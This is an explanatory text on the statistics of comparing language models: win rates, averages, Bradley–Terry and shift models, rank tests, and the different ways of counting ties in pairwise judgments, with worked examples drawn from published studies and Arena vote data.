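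Poor calibration can sometimes be fixed too. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons matched human scores better than absolute ratings did, but that this advantage disappeared after recalibration. The ratings had ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons had, but placed them at the wrong points on the scale.

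Sood accepts that win rates are not enough for safety thresholds or cost-benefit calculations. Those require a score whose size means something.

### Scores that can be averaged

The ordinal objection doesn't apply to pass/fail outcomes. Two values have only one step between them, so renumbering can change the size of A's lead but can't reverse it. The average is the share of prompts the model passed, and A's lead in averages equals its net win rate, so the first and fourth views agree here.

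Quantities in real units, such as minutes, also have meaningful averages. If a model saves ten minutes on one task and loses four on another, it has saved six minutes in total. The same goes for money, or for the number of errors someone has to fix. Readers may care about other things too, but they know what the average measures.

Rubrics are harder because, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, one annotator might score every answer between 0 and 10 while another scores them all between 90 and 100. They recommend *anchoring* the scale by showing every annotator an example of the best and the worst possible answer. This can work for translation, where good answers resemble each other, but not for stories, which can be excellent in many ways. Anchoring the two ends also doesn't make the steps between them equal.

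Even with equal steps between ratings, rounding can reverse a small lead. Suppose annotators round every fraction up. If A's two answers are worth 3.0 and 4.0, they get a 3 and a 4. If B's are both worth 3.1, each gets a 4. B then has the higher average rating, 4 against 3.5, although A's answers are better on average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore prefer continuous scales.

They also tested the usual 1–5 ratings on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Earlier research suggested five results, such as readers preferring each model to the next smaller one. The average ratings recovered only two of these. All five appeared when annotators read stories from two sources and estimated how often they would prefer one source to the other. That result supports using the win rate for creative writing, where it's hard to say what a one-point difference in ratings means.

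For more factual work, a rubric can list yes-or-no requirements, each worth a stated number of points. A model's score is then the average number of points its answers earn. The weights are still a choice, but readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

### Averages and pairwise rankings on the same data

Before today's chatbots, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argued in *Better than Average* that researchers in language processing should replace average scores with Bradley–Terry strengths. They reanalysed 296 evaluations of systems for translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue, using 18 automatic metrics. The two methods ordered 9% of the pairs of systems differently and ranked different systems first in 40% of the evaluations.

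With two systems, Bradley–Terry ranks first the one that scores higher on more test items. Peyrard and colleagues think this is usually right, because choosing the system with the higher average when the two methods disagree means believing that the better system does worse on most items. They also consider a system that is slightly worse on many easy items but much better on a few hard ones, and reply that if the hard items matter more, the test should include more of them.

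That reply works if the evaluator knows beforehand which items matter. It doesn't help with a model that occasionally gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, because the severity depends on the answer rather than the question.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, studied the same question on three data sets. Nine models detected toxic comments, eight classified the sentiment of reviews, and six rewrote text to reverse its emotional tone. For each data set, Levtsov and Ustalov ranked the models by standard overall scores, such as accuracy. They also ran pairwise contests, in which the model closer to the correct answer won, and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the results.

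On toxic comments, accuracy and Bradley–Terry ranked the models very differently, with a correlation of −0.23. The least accurate model, XGBoost, came first in the pairwise ranking. It was right 75% of the time and always gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When it was right, it narrowly beat a rival that gave the right answer a probability of 97%. When it was wrong, it lost by a huge margin, but the contests recorded only which model won, not by how much. After Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every model's output to 0 or 1, 88% of contests were ties and the correlation rose to 0.93. Part of the original disagreement therefore arose because the contests rewarded confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

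In the rewriting task, they added long random strings to 5% of each system's outputs. The top system's average edit distance (the number of changes needed to reach the reference text) rose from 162 to 273. In pairwise ranking, the damaged version still came second, behind only the undamaged version. Its average chrF, a measure of overlapping characters, also barely changed, falling from 81.3 to 80.0. So averaging gives a large failure more weight only if the score reflects how large the failure is.

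Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that overall scores rank models more reliably but underestimate strong models that make rare, serious errors. They suggest using overall scores where quality is easy to define and pairwise comparisons where it isn't, as in open-ended writing. Their data sets are old and contain no recent frontier models. Calling this an underestimate is a value judgement, because one garbage output in twenty may be a minor nuisance in a drafting tool but would rule out a model that writes prescriptions.

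## Whether the difference is a constant shift

Readers often take "A is 3 points better" to mean that A scores about 3 points more than B on every prompt. The rank-based estimate explicitly assumes something like this, but the average does not. If the assumption holds, the methods that report points all estimate the same number. Otherwise, they can disagree even about which model is better.

### The shift model

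Small, Gastwirth and colleagues (2006), in *R-Estimates vs. GMM*, state the assumption formally for two independent samples. Let F(x) be the share of B's scores at or below x, and G(x) the same share for A. The model says that one constant Δ makes this true for every x:

F(x) = G(x + Δ)

So if we subtracted Δ from each of A's scores, the result would have exactly B's distribution, with the same spread and the same tails. For paired scores, the corresponding assumption is about the difference on each prompt:

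difference on prompt i = Δ + noiseᵢ

The noise must be symmetric around zero, so that A's lead is 5 points above its usual size as often as it is 5 points below.

Under either version, every measure in points gives the same answer. Adding Δ to all the scores raises the mean, the median and every other quantile by Δ. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator for independent samples also estimates Δ, because each difference between an A score and a B score is Δ plus the gap between two draws from a single distribution, and that gap is as likely to be positive as negative. With paired scores, a symmetric distribution of differences has the same mean and median, and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator for paired scores estimates that value too. An analyst can therefore choose among the mean, the median and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate on precision alone.

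The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption about a quality that nobody observes. A's answer has quality u_A plus noise, B's has quality u_B plus noise from the same distribution, and the better answer wins. A therefore wins whenever B's noise exceeds A's by less than u_A − u_B. If the gap between the two noises follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails, the result is:

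P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, in which latent strength is a shift measured relative to noise. The noise has a standard logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.81, so A's lead of 0.36 units in data set 1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### The same win rate from different shifts

Suppose that the differences within prompts follow a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation s. Then:

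win rate = Φ(Δ / s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. A shift of 1 point with a spread of 2 gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. A shift of 10 points with a spread of 20 also gives 69%. Verdicts depend only on the ratio of shift to spread, so we can't distinguish these two cases from verdicts alone, however many we collect.

Greater consistency also raises the win rate. If the shift stays at 1 point, reducing the spread from 2 to 1 raises the win rate from 69% to 84%.

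The shape of the distribution matters as well. Gasparyan and colleagues work out the win rate for two independent sets of scores that are spread evenly over a range of width a, with one set δ points higher:

win rate = ½ + (2a − δ)δ / (2a²)

If the range is 20 points wide, a shift of 10 points gives a win rate of 87.5%, and any shift of 20 points or more gives 100%. A win rate of 100% therefore shows only that the shift is at least 20 points.

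### Ceilings and floors

A constant shift is impossible on a bounded scale when some scores are already near the limit. For example, if one model scores 98 out of 100, another can't score 5 points higher.

Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, reanalyse a small surgical trial that shows how badly the assumption can fit. Patients rated their shoulder pain from 1 (none) to 5 (severe):

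| Pain score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New suction procedure | 16 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is a reduction of 2 points. But adding 2 to every treated patient's score would leave nobody below 3, while five of the 19 control patients scored 1 or 2. No other constant would make the two groups match either, because 16 of the 22 treated patients share one score and the controls are spread over the whole scale. The win rate doesn't assume a constant shift. The treated patient had less pain in 84% of random pairings with a control patient, counting ties as half.

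Sometimes the shift is constant on a different scale. Suppose that A has 1.5 times B's odds of solving each problem in a benchmark. On problems that B solves half the time, A's chance is 60%, a gain of 10 percentage points. On problems that B solves 95% of the time, A's chance is 96.6%, a gain of 1.6 points. The shift in log-odds is 0.41 in both cases.

Costs and running times also often differ by a constant percentage. If A needs 20% less time on every task, it saves 2 minutes on a ten-minute task and 48 minutes on a four-hour one. *Analyzing lognormal data* points out that two lognormal distributions with different centres have different shapes even if their relative spread is the same, so shifting one by a constant number of minutes can't produce the other. An analyst can instead estimate the shift between the logarithms and convert it to a percentage saving.

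### Unequal spread

One model may be very good on some prompts and poor on others, while another is consistent. *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test* (Karch, 2021) gives an invented example with four levels of improvement after therapy. In the control group, 20% of patients are at the bottom level, 30% at each middle level and 20% at the top. In the treatment group, the shares are 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. The average and the median are the same in both groups, and neither group is more likely to win a random pairing. The groups still differ, because the treatment produces fewer failures and fewer complete recoveries.

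Unequal spread is a particular problem for latent strengths, because Bradley–Terry gives every AI model the same noise. Suppose that the quality of answers is normally distributed and that the noise is independent:

| Model | Average quality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

B beats C 76% of the time, and A beats B 62% of the time. Adding the log-odds predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. A is better than B on average and beats B head to head, but it wins less often against C than B does, so ranking A and B by their results against C alone would put B first.

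### Many small gains and one disaster

The six differences in data set 2 were 4, −1, 6, 3, −2 and 8. Changing the −2 to −60 makes them badly skewed, because A then loses by a huge margin on one prompt.

| Measure of A's lead | Original data | With −60 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 67% | 67% |
| Median difference | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimate | 3 | 3 |
| Average difference | 3 | −6.7 |

The disaster affects the signed-rank test only through its rank, which would be the same at −9 as at −60. That rank is now the highest, so B's rank sum rises from 3 to 7 and the p-value rises from 0.156 to 0.56. The estimate doesn't change, because the pairwise averages that involve this prompt were already at or below the median.

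Six prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion from either column. The rank-based interval now runs from −60 to 8 and the t-interval from −34 to 21. Suppose there were 600 prompts, with each of the six differences occurring 100 times. The 95% interval for the Hodges–Lehmann estimate would shrink to between 2.5 and 3.5 points in A's favour, while the interval for the average would run from −8.6 to −4.7. Both estimates would be precise, but they would have opposite signs.

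### What the Hodges–Lehmann estimate measures without symmetry

When the differences are skewed, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator for paired scores still estimates a well-defined quantity, the *pseudomedian*. If we repeatedly picked two prompts at random and averaged A's leads on them, the pseudomedian would be the median of those averages.

The pseudomedian is the middle result when we average over pairs of prompts, which places it between the median and the mean. The median is the middle result for single prompts. If we averaged over ever larger groups, the middle result would approach the mean. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a long right tail, the median is 0.69 and the pseudomedian is 0.84.

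The pseudomedian is well defined, but a buyer is unlikely to want the median result over pairs of prompts. It is appealing when the differences are symmetrically distributed, because it then equals the mean and is less sensitive to stray errors. When they are strongly skewed, an analyst should label it as the pseudomedian and report the mean next to it.

### Why the Mann–Whitney test is not a test of medians

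If two distributions differ only by a shift, researchers can safely describe the Mann–Whitney test as a comparison of medians, as they often do, because any shift moves the median. In other cases this description can be wrong. Hart objected to it in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians* (*BMJ*, 2001) because differences in spread can matter too.

Karch simulated two sets of scores that both have a median of 0.5. Scores in the first set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, half lie between 0 and 0.5 and the other half between 0.5 and 1.5. As the samples grew, the test rejected in nearly every run. The test detects a real difference, because the second set wins 56% of random pairings, but a researcher who reported a difference in medians would be wrong.

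Because its p-value assumes identical distributions when neither side is ahead, the test can also give false alarms about the win rate. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that a difference in spread alone may produce a small p-value, even if the means and medians are equal. In another of Karch's simulations, two normal distributions had the same centre, but one had four times the variance and one sample was twice as large as the other. A test at the 5% level rejected about 9% of the time, and larger samples didn't help. (Karch says that the larger sample had the larger variance. By the large-sample formula, that arrangement would give about 3%, and the reverse about 9%.)

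### What the Brunner–Munzel test repairs

The Brunner–Munzel test checks whether the win rate between random A and B scores is 50%, without assuming that the two distributions are otherwise the same. It uses the same estimate of the win rate as the Mann–Whitney test but estimates the standard error from the data.

To do this, find the share of B's scores that each A score beats, and the share of A's scores that beat each B score. If v_A and v_B are the variances of these two sets of shares, and n_A and n_B are the sample sizes, then:

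t = (win rate − ½) / √(v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B)

In the earlier example, A scored 66, 70 and 80, and B scored 60, 65 and 71. A's scores beat 2/3, 2/3 and all of B's, respectively, and B's scores lose to all, all and 1/3 of A's. The variances of these two sets of fractions are 0.037 and 0.148, so the standard error of the win rate is 0.25. The win rate of 78% is therefore only 1.1 standard errors above an even match.

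In Karch's simulations, the Brunner–Munzel test was nearly always at least as likely as the Mann–Whitney test to detect a real difference. Yet it was almost unknown in psychology. A search of the field's journals from 2015 to 2020 found two articles that mentioned it and 3,350 that mentioned Mann–Whitney.

It has weaknesses in small samples. According to Schüürhuis and colleagues, it rejects too often there, particularly at strict thresholds such as 0.005. Its intervals can also include impossible values. In their example with 17 observations, the win rate is 80% and the 95% interval runs from 55% to 105%. A permutation version, which repeatedly shuffles the scores between the two groups to see what chance would produce, gives more reliable p-values, and Karch recommends it. Schüürhuis and colleagues propose another test, which compares the estimated variance with the highest value possible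 for a given win rate. Its intervals stay between 0 and 100%. (Edgar Brunner is an author of both this test and the original.)

None of these tests restores a shift in points. They make the claim about the win rate safer when the shift model is wrong.

### Hand's paradox

The Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel tests both compare answers to unrelated prompts. That comparison can favour a different model from the one that wins on most prompts:

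| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A wins two of the three prompts. But if we compare each A score with every B score, A's 3 wins once, its 5 wins twice and its 1 never wins, so A wins three of the nine pairings.

The statistician David Hand described this possibility in 1992. Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, use the same numbers for patients under two treatments, where higher scores are worse. They also show that the same two lists of scores can give other results. If A had scored 1, 3 and 5 on the three prompts, in that order, it would have been a point behind on each and won none. If the scores had been unrelated across prompts, A would have won a third of them. In all three cases, A's win rate in random pairings is one in three.

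The two lists also fit the shift model for independent samples perfectly, because subtracting 1 from each of B's scores gives A's scores. The assumption about differences within prompts fails, because those differences are 1, 1 and −5. Separate score distributions, however detailed, therefore can't show which model wins more prompts.

The paradox can also occur with ordinary-looking data. Greenland and colleagues report that it can happen with two normal distributions of equal spread whenever their means are less than 1.35 standard deviations apart, which covers every random-pairing win rate between 17% and 83%. However, the two models' scores must be related in an unusual way. If the scores are jointly normal, random pairings and same-prompt comparisons always favour the same model, although the win rates can still differ a lot. With means half a standard deviation apart and a correlation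 of 0.9 between the models' scores, the better model wins 64% of random pairings and 87% of same-prompt comparisons.

Greenland and colleagues were responding to a widely downloaded article about a diet drug that left patients one pound lighter on average than a placebo did. A random patient on the drug was heavier than a random patient on the placebo 48.6% of the time, and the article wrongly called this the share of patients who got worse. The drug would have made nobody worse if it made every patient one pound lighter.

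In medicine the confusion is hard to avoid, because researchers usually can't observe the same patient under both treatments. *On Causal Inferences* and *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) both stress that making up for this takes strong assumptions. The second paper, which is about clinical trials, gives a constant additive effect as an example of what would make the two comparisons agree, and it favors the comparison within patients. AI evaluators can avoid the problem much more easily, because they can give both models the same prompt and count how often each does better.

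Michael Fay and colleagues worked out in 2018 what the random-pairing win rate means. If all six scores are listed from lowest to highest, going from B to A moves the answer up one place on prompts 1 and 2 and down five places on prompt 3. The average change is one place down out of six, or −1/6, which equals the random-pairing win rate of 1/3 minus 1/2. Unlike the win rate on the same prompts, the random-pairing win rate therefore depends partly on the size of each change, measured in places.

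### How to check for a constant shift

The simplest check for independent samples is a plot of quantile differences. The first point is the score below which 10% of A's answers fall, minus the corresponding score for B. The next points are the same difference at 20%, 30% and so on. Under the shift model, the plot is a flat line at height Δ, apart from noise. A rising line means that A's scores are more spread out than B's. If A leads, a line that falls towards zero at the right suggests a ceiling on the scores, and a sharp drop at the far left suggests that A has a few terrible answers.

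Small and colleagues provide a real data set to try this on. It compares genetic damage in 16 people who lived in Taiwanese buildings made with radioactive steel and in 7 people who didn't. Here are the differences, exposed minus unexposed, in damage signals per 1,000 cells:

| Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 12.3 | 22.0 |

The averages differ by 8.7, and a Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the shift based on quartiles is also 8.7. But a shift of 8.7 describes only the middle of the data, because the difference is much smaller at the bottom and much larger at the top.

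With only 23 people, such a slope could be due to chance, so Small and colleagues test whether it is. They subtract a candidate shift from the exposed group's values, pool everyone's values, and divide the ordered list into quarters. If the candidate is right, exposed and unexposed people should be mixed evenly through all four quarters. One test checks only for a remaining difference in level, and another checks for any uneven pattern. They run both tests for each candidate and plot the two p-values.

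At a shift of 8.69, the test of level gives a p-value of 1.00, so the centres line up as well as they possibly could. The general test gives 0.021, because all 11 people in the lowest and highest quarters belong to the exposed group. So the shift that looks best is itself a poor fit. (Some smaller shifts pass the general test, so the data don't rule out every constant.)

A common shortcut is to choose the shift that fits best according to the general test, then check whether that fit is acceptable. Here, this gives a shift of 2.5, and the test does not reject the fit. In simulations with 24 observations per group, where the shift model was true, this version of the test rejected it in 0.1% of runs instead of the intended 5%, so it will miss many cases where the model is false. Small and colleagues suggest estimating the shift first and testing the fit separately.

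If the constant shift looks doubtful, you can still use the raw pairings. The exposed person had more damage in 87 of the 112 pairings, or 78%.

For paired scores, an evaluator should plot A's lead on each prompt against the average of the two models' scores. Leads that shrink at the high end are a sign of a ceiling in the scores. A plot of quantile differences ignores which scores belong to the same prompt, and in Hand's paradox it would be flat at −1.

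You can also check symmetry by hand by sorting the differences and averaging the lowest with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. For the original data set 2, these midpoints are 3, 2.5 and 3.5, which is close to constant, as symmetry implies. With the −60, they are −26, 2.5 and 3.5. In small samples, though, even constant midpoints are weak evidence of symmetry, because a disaster that happens once in 200 prompts probably won't appear among the first 50.

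### What each view can still claim

The win rate is still valid, because "A beats B on 67% of prompts like these" is equally true with the −2 and with the −60. Without symmetry, however, the win rate may favour the model with the lower average.

The same goes for a latent strength when there are only two models. With three or more, unequal noise can make the predictions for untested pairings wrong, as in the earlier example, where the prediction was 84% but should have been 74%.

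The rank methods are affected most when the difference is not a constant shift. A significant signed-rank test then shows only that the differences are not symmetric around zero, which could mean a lead, a skew or both. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate describes the pseudomedian of the differences instead of a lead that applies everywhere, and its interval is no longer exact because its probabilities are calculated by assuming symmetry.

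If the scores are in units that can be added up, the average difference still reflects the total gain or loss, however unevenly it is spread across prompts. It doesn't describe a typical prompt, and when rare, severe failures dominate it, the usual confidence interval is unreliable until the sample includes a fair number of those failures.

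## What a tie means and how it changes the estimate

The judge in data set 1 called 44 of the 200 comparisons a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 59%, but other ways of counting ties give anywhere from 48% to 70%. The right way to count them depends partly on what the ties mean, and judges call ties for several different reasons.

### Why a judge might call a tie

The obvious reason for a tie is that the two answers are equally good. This doesn't mean the models are equally good, because the prompt may be easy. Almost any two models will tie when a user asks for the capital of France.

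The answers can also be equally bad. Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and from 2023 to 2024 about 19% of its votes were ties and 17% were "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million of these votes on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose even when the same voter judged the same pair, so voters had apparently become harder to please. The share of ordinary ties stayed the same, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes also held steady in 2024.

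If an analyst merges the two kinds of tie and counts each as half a win, the stronger model's win rate can fall even when neither model has changed. In fourteen pairs that Chen and colleagues could follow across both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes. If the stronger model wins 80% of decisive votes and ordinary ties stay at 19% of all votes, that rise alone would lower its win rate from 69.7% to 67.3%. If the analyst dropped all ties instead, its share would stay at 80%.

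Some ties reflect an indifferent judge or a question that makes it easy to be indifferent. GPT-5 called far fewer ties when it compared answers directly than when it scored them separately.

With AI judges, a tie may also mean that the judge contradicted itself. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, show the judge each pair in both orders. They count a win only if the same model wins both times, and otherwise record a tie worth half a win. If the judge picks a winner every time, this gives the same score as averaging the two orders, because a contradiction is one win and one loss, which average to half a win.

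Such contradictions are common. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two texts expressed more certainty. Swapping the order produced conflicting verdicts on 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and on which model had written the text. When a stronger judge, GPT-5.1, reviewed the conflicts, it labeled half of them ties, picked a winner in about 15%, and again gave conflicting verdicts on the remaining third. So most of these pairs seem to be close, at least for AI judges.

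Stricter rules for counting a win create more ties and therefore smaller leads. On one of Jindal and colleagues' test sets, their newly trained model had a win rate of 65.9% with one judge and 63.8% with another. When a win required both judges to agree in both orders, the win rate fell to 63.1%.

### Four percentages from the same verdicts

Here is data set 1 under the four simple encodings. The last column shows what each model would score if the two were evenly matched and still tied 22% of the time.

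| Tie encoding | A | B | Even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 48% | 30% | 39% |
| Half a win each | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| Ties dropped | 61.5% | 38.5% | 50% |
| Wins or ties | 70% | 52% | 61% |

A is nine points above an even match whether ties count as nothing, half a win or a whole win. But readers tend to compare every percentage with 50%, so they would take the 48% (counting ties as nothing) to mean that A is slightly worse than B, and the 70% (counting ties as whole wins) to mean that A's lead is more than twice as large as it is.

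"Wins or ties" can also exceed 50% for both models at once, as it does here. The two figures add up to 122% because each tie counts for both sides. Both developers could truthfully say that their model matches or beats the other most of the time, so this measure is a poor way to show which model is better. Counting ties as wins makes sense when the question is whether a model is at least as good as some standard, as in GDPval's comparison with human experts.

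Dropping the ties gives the share of comparisons that A won, out of those where the judge had a preference. That may be what a researcher wants, but like the win ratio, it doesn't show how often the choice of model matters.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

An analyst can also extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties as well as wins. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard ways to do this. Both add one number, ν, that controls how common ties are.

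Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't detect small differences. If the difference that the judge perceives is below a threshold, the result is a tie:

P(A wins) = γ_A / (γ_A + νγ_B)

P(B wins) = γ_B / (νγ_A + γ_B)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Here γ_A and γ_B are the two strengths, and the threshold, measured in log-strength, is ln ν. If ν is 1, the threshold is zero and this becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

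Davidson's model, from 1970, instead gives the tie its own share of the total:

P(A wins) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + ν√(γ_Aγ_B))

P(B wins) = γ_B / (γ_A + γ_B + ν√(γ_Aγ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(γ_Aγ_B) / (γ_A + γ_B + ν√(γ_Aγ_B))

This becomes Bradley–Terry if ν is 0. In both models, ties become rarer as the strengths move apart.

Davidson's model is the easier one to fit to data set 1. Dividing the first line by the second leaves γ_A / γ_B, so the strength ratio is 96/60 = 1.6, a lead of 82 Elo points. With two models, this is exactly what an analyst would get by dropping the ties and fitting Bradley–Terry. (With three or more models that share one ν, the two methods can differ.)

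For Rao–Kupper, we need the odds that A wins and the odds that A wins or ties:

odds of a win = (γ_A / γ_B) / ν = 96/104 = 0.923

odds of a win or tie = (γ_A / γ_B) × ν = 140/60 = 2.333

Multiplying the two lines cancels ν and gives a squared strength ratio of 2.154, so the ratio is 1.47, a lead of 67 Elo points. Rao–Kupper therefore averages the log-odds of the two extreme encodings, 48% and 70%. Half credit instead averages the percentages to get 59%, then converts that to log-odds, which gives a lead of 63 points.

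### Why the leads differ

Rao–Kupper puts loss, tie and win in order on one scale, with two cut-off points between them. Davidson treats whether there is a winner and which AI model wins as separate questions.

It helps to ask what would happen if the judge had to pick a winner in each of the 44 ties:

| Method | Strength ratio | Lead in Elo points | Ties that would go to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 1.44 | 63 | 22 of 44 |
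| Rao–Kupper | 1.47 | 67 | 23 of 44 |
| Davidson | 1.60 | 82 | 27 of 44 |

Under Rao–Kupper, ties are the closest comparisons, so if the judge had to break them, they would split almost evenly, with A winning about 23 of the 44. Under Davidson, ties are unrelated to which model would have won, so A would win about 27, the same 61.5% share as in the decisive verdicts. An evaluator could ask the judge to break the ties, but 44 are too few to distinguish these two outcomes. The original verdicts can't show which formula is right, because with only two AI models both formulas reproduce the counts of wins, ties and losses exactly.

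The choice of method matters more when there are more ties. With 440 ties instead of 44, A's lead would be 21 Elo points with half credit and 47 with Rao–Kupper, but still 82 with Davidson.

Even so, the three leads of 63, 67 and 82 points support similar conclusions. Each is about 2.9 standard errors above zero, so the evidence that A is better is equally strong. They also lead to similar predictions. Suppose B's record against C is the same as A's record against B. Rao–Kupper then predicts that A will win 58% of its comparisons with C and tie 20%, while Davidson predicts 57% and 21%. If ties count as half a win, A's predicted win rate is about 67% under both models and under half-credit Bradley–Terry.

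The three methods in effect measure strength in different units. An 82-point lead from a Davidson fit means that the stronger model is expected to win 61.5% of the verdicts that aren't ties. Its chance of winning the next comparison is lower, because that comparison may end in a tie. Converting leads from different tie models into chances of a win, a tie and a loss makes them comparable.

### When one tie parameter isn't enough

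A single ν implies that every pair of equally matched models ties at the same rate. Ameli and colleagues tested this on 129 models in 1.37 million Arena comparisons, 20.4% of which were ties. With one tie parameter, both the Rao–Kupper and the Davidson model had errors of more than 10% on ties.

A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs that had met would fit better but might just fit the noise. Their *factored tie model* is a compromise. It gives each AI model i a short list of fitted numbers, gᵢ, and a list of fixed numbers, φᵢ, and combines them for each pair:

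ln νᵢⱼ = gᵢ · φⱼ + gⱼ · φᵢ

The dots mean we multiply the lists entry by entry and add the results. If each list had one entry and every φ were 1, the formula would reduce to gᵢ + gⱼ, so each AI model would have its own tendency to tie. Longer lists allow more complicated patterns.

Factored ties reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit for wins and losses by a similar amount. Some of this improvement is expected because the version that Ameli and colleagues feature most has 20 fitted tie parameters per AI model, 2,580 in all. The top of the ranking stayed much the same under all the methods they compared, and the ranking depended less on how they treated ties than on whether they modelled correlations between AI models. Factored ties are therefore most useful for predicting how often two particular models will tie.

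*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) lets the tie parameter depend on the prompt, so it can predict more ties on easy questions. It also treats "both are bad" as a fourth outcome, which becomes more likely when both models have low strengths, so the overall level of the strengths matters, unlike in ordinary Bradley–Terry. The drawback is that a model's absolute level may seem to fall just because voters have become pickier, as they did on Arena.

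### Does a tie show that two models are close?

A half-credit rating system treats a tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong. Under Elo with k = 32, a model that leads by 200 points loses about 8 points when it ties. If the models tied because the prompt was easy, that loss is unjustified.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether these updates help. They used three sets of Arena battles, covering text, search and images, in which 30–40% of the results were draws. They went through each set in order, predicting each battle's result as a win, loss or draw from the current ratings and then updating them. They tested four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each battle.

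Ignoring draws when updating ratings made predictions more accurate by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. The gains are small, however. For example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

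Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity to see when draws happen. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings barely affected the draw rate, which fell only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, to roughly 0.9 times the usual rate.

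Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger link between ties and closeness. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, compared with 21.1% among the pairs where the better model won no more than 60% of those votes. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the lead was −0.575. However, there were only 34 pairs, and only six of them were close.

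The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. These are the tie rates that the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models predict, using the values of ν from data set 1:

| Lead in Elo points | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 22% |
| 100 | 21% | 22% |
| 200 | 17% | 20% |
| 400 | 8% | 14% |

Even if one of these models were exactly right, a lead of 100 points would hardly change the tie rate. Most of the battles in Tang's data were probably between AI models of fairly similar strength, so we shouldn't expect closeness to predict draws well there. Lee's pairs were often far apart, and in the median pair the better model won 82% of decisive votes, a lead of over 250 points. Tang's draws probably also include "both are bad" votes, which two models can get whether or not they are close in strength, since ordinary ties alone made up only about 19% of Arena's votes.

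A single tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good, and often better evidence that the prompt was easy. A high tie rate over hundreds of votes is somewhat better evidence that the models are close. This is a reason not to treat every tie as proof of equality when fitting strengths. A win rate that counts each tie as half a win can still describe what happened, because for a user who sends easy prompts, the choice of model often makes no difference.

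Ties can also be useful to a method designed for them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, studied a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The usual version relies on Bradley–Terry, which cannot represent ties, and adding tied pairs to the training data made the models worse at translation and summarisation. When the researchers replaced Bradley–Terry with Rao–Kupper or Davidson, they could add the same pairs without this loss.

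### Whether ties make a lead harder to detect

Lee also recalculated how many judgments an evaluator needs under different encodings to have a 90% chance of detecting a small margin. The *margin* is the distance between A's win rate and 50%. Lee used the 10th-percentile margin, which is smaller than the margins of about nine pairs in ten.

| Tie encoding | 10th-percentile margin | Judgments needed |
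|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a win each | 0.105 | 300 |
| Ties count against the first-listed model | 0.093 | 385 |

The exact numbers are doubtful. Lee's own formula, 2.63 divided by the squared margin, gives 149, 239 and 304 judgments, and the 10th percentile with ties dropped is 0.082 in the main results, not 0.133. Still, by either calculation, the last encoding seems to require about twice as many judgments as the first.

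Much of the apparent increase from half credit is not real, because the 186 judgments are all decisive, whereas the 300 include ties. The formula also assumes that every judgment varies as much as a coin flip, but half-credit scores vary less, as the standard error for data set 1 showed.

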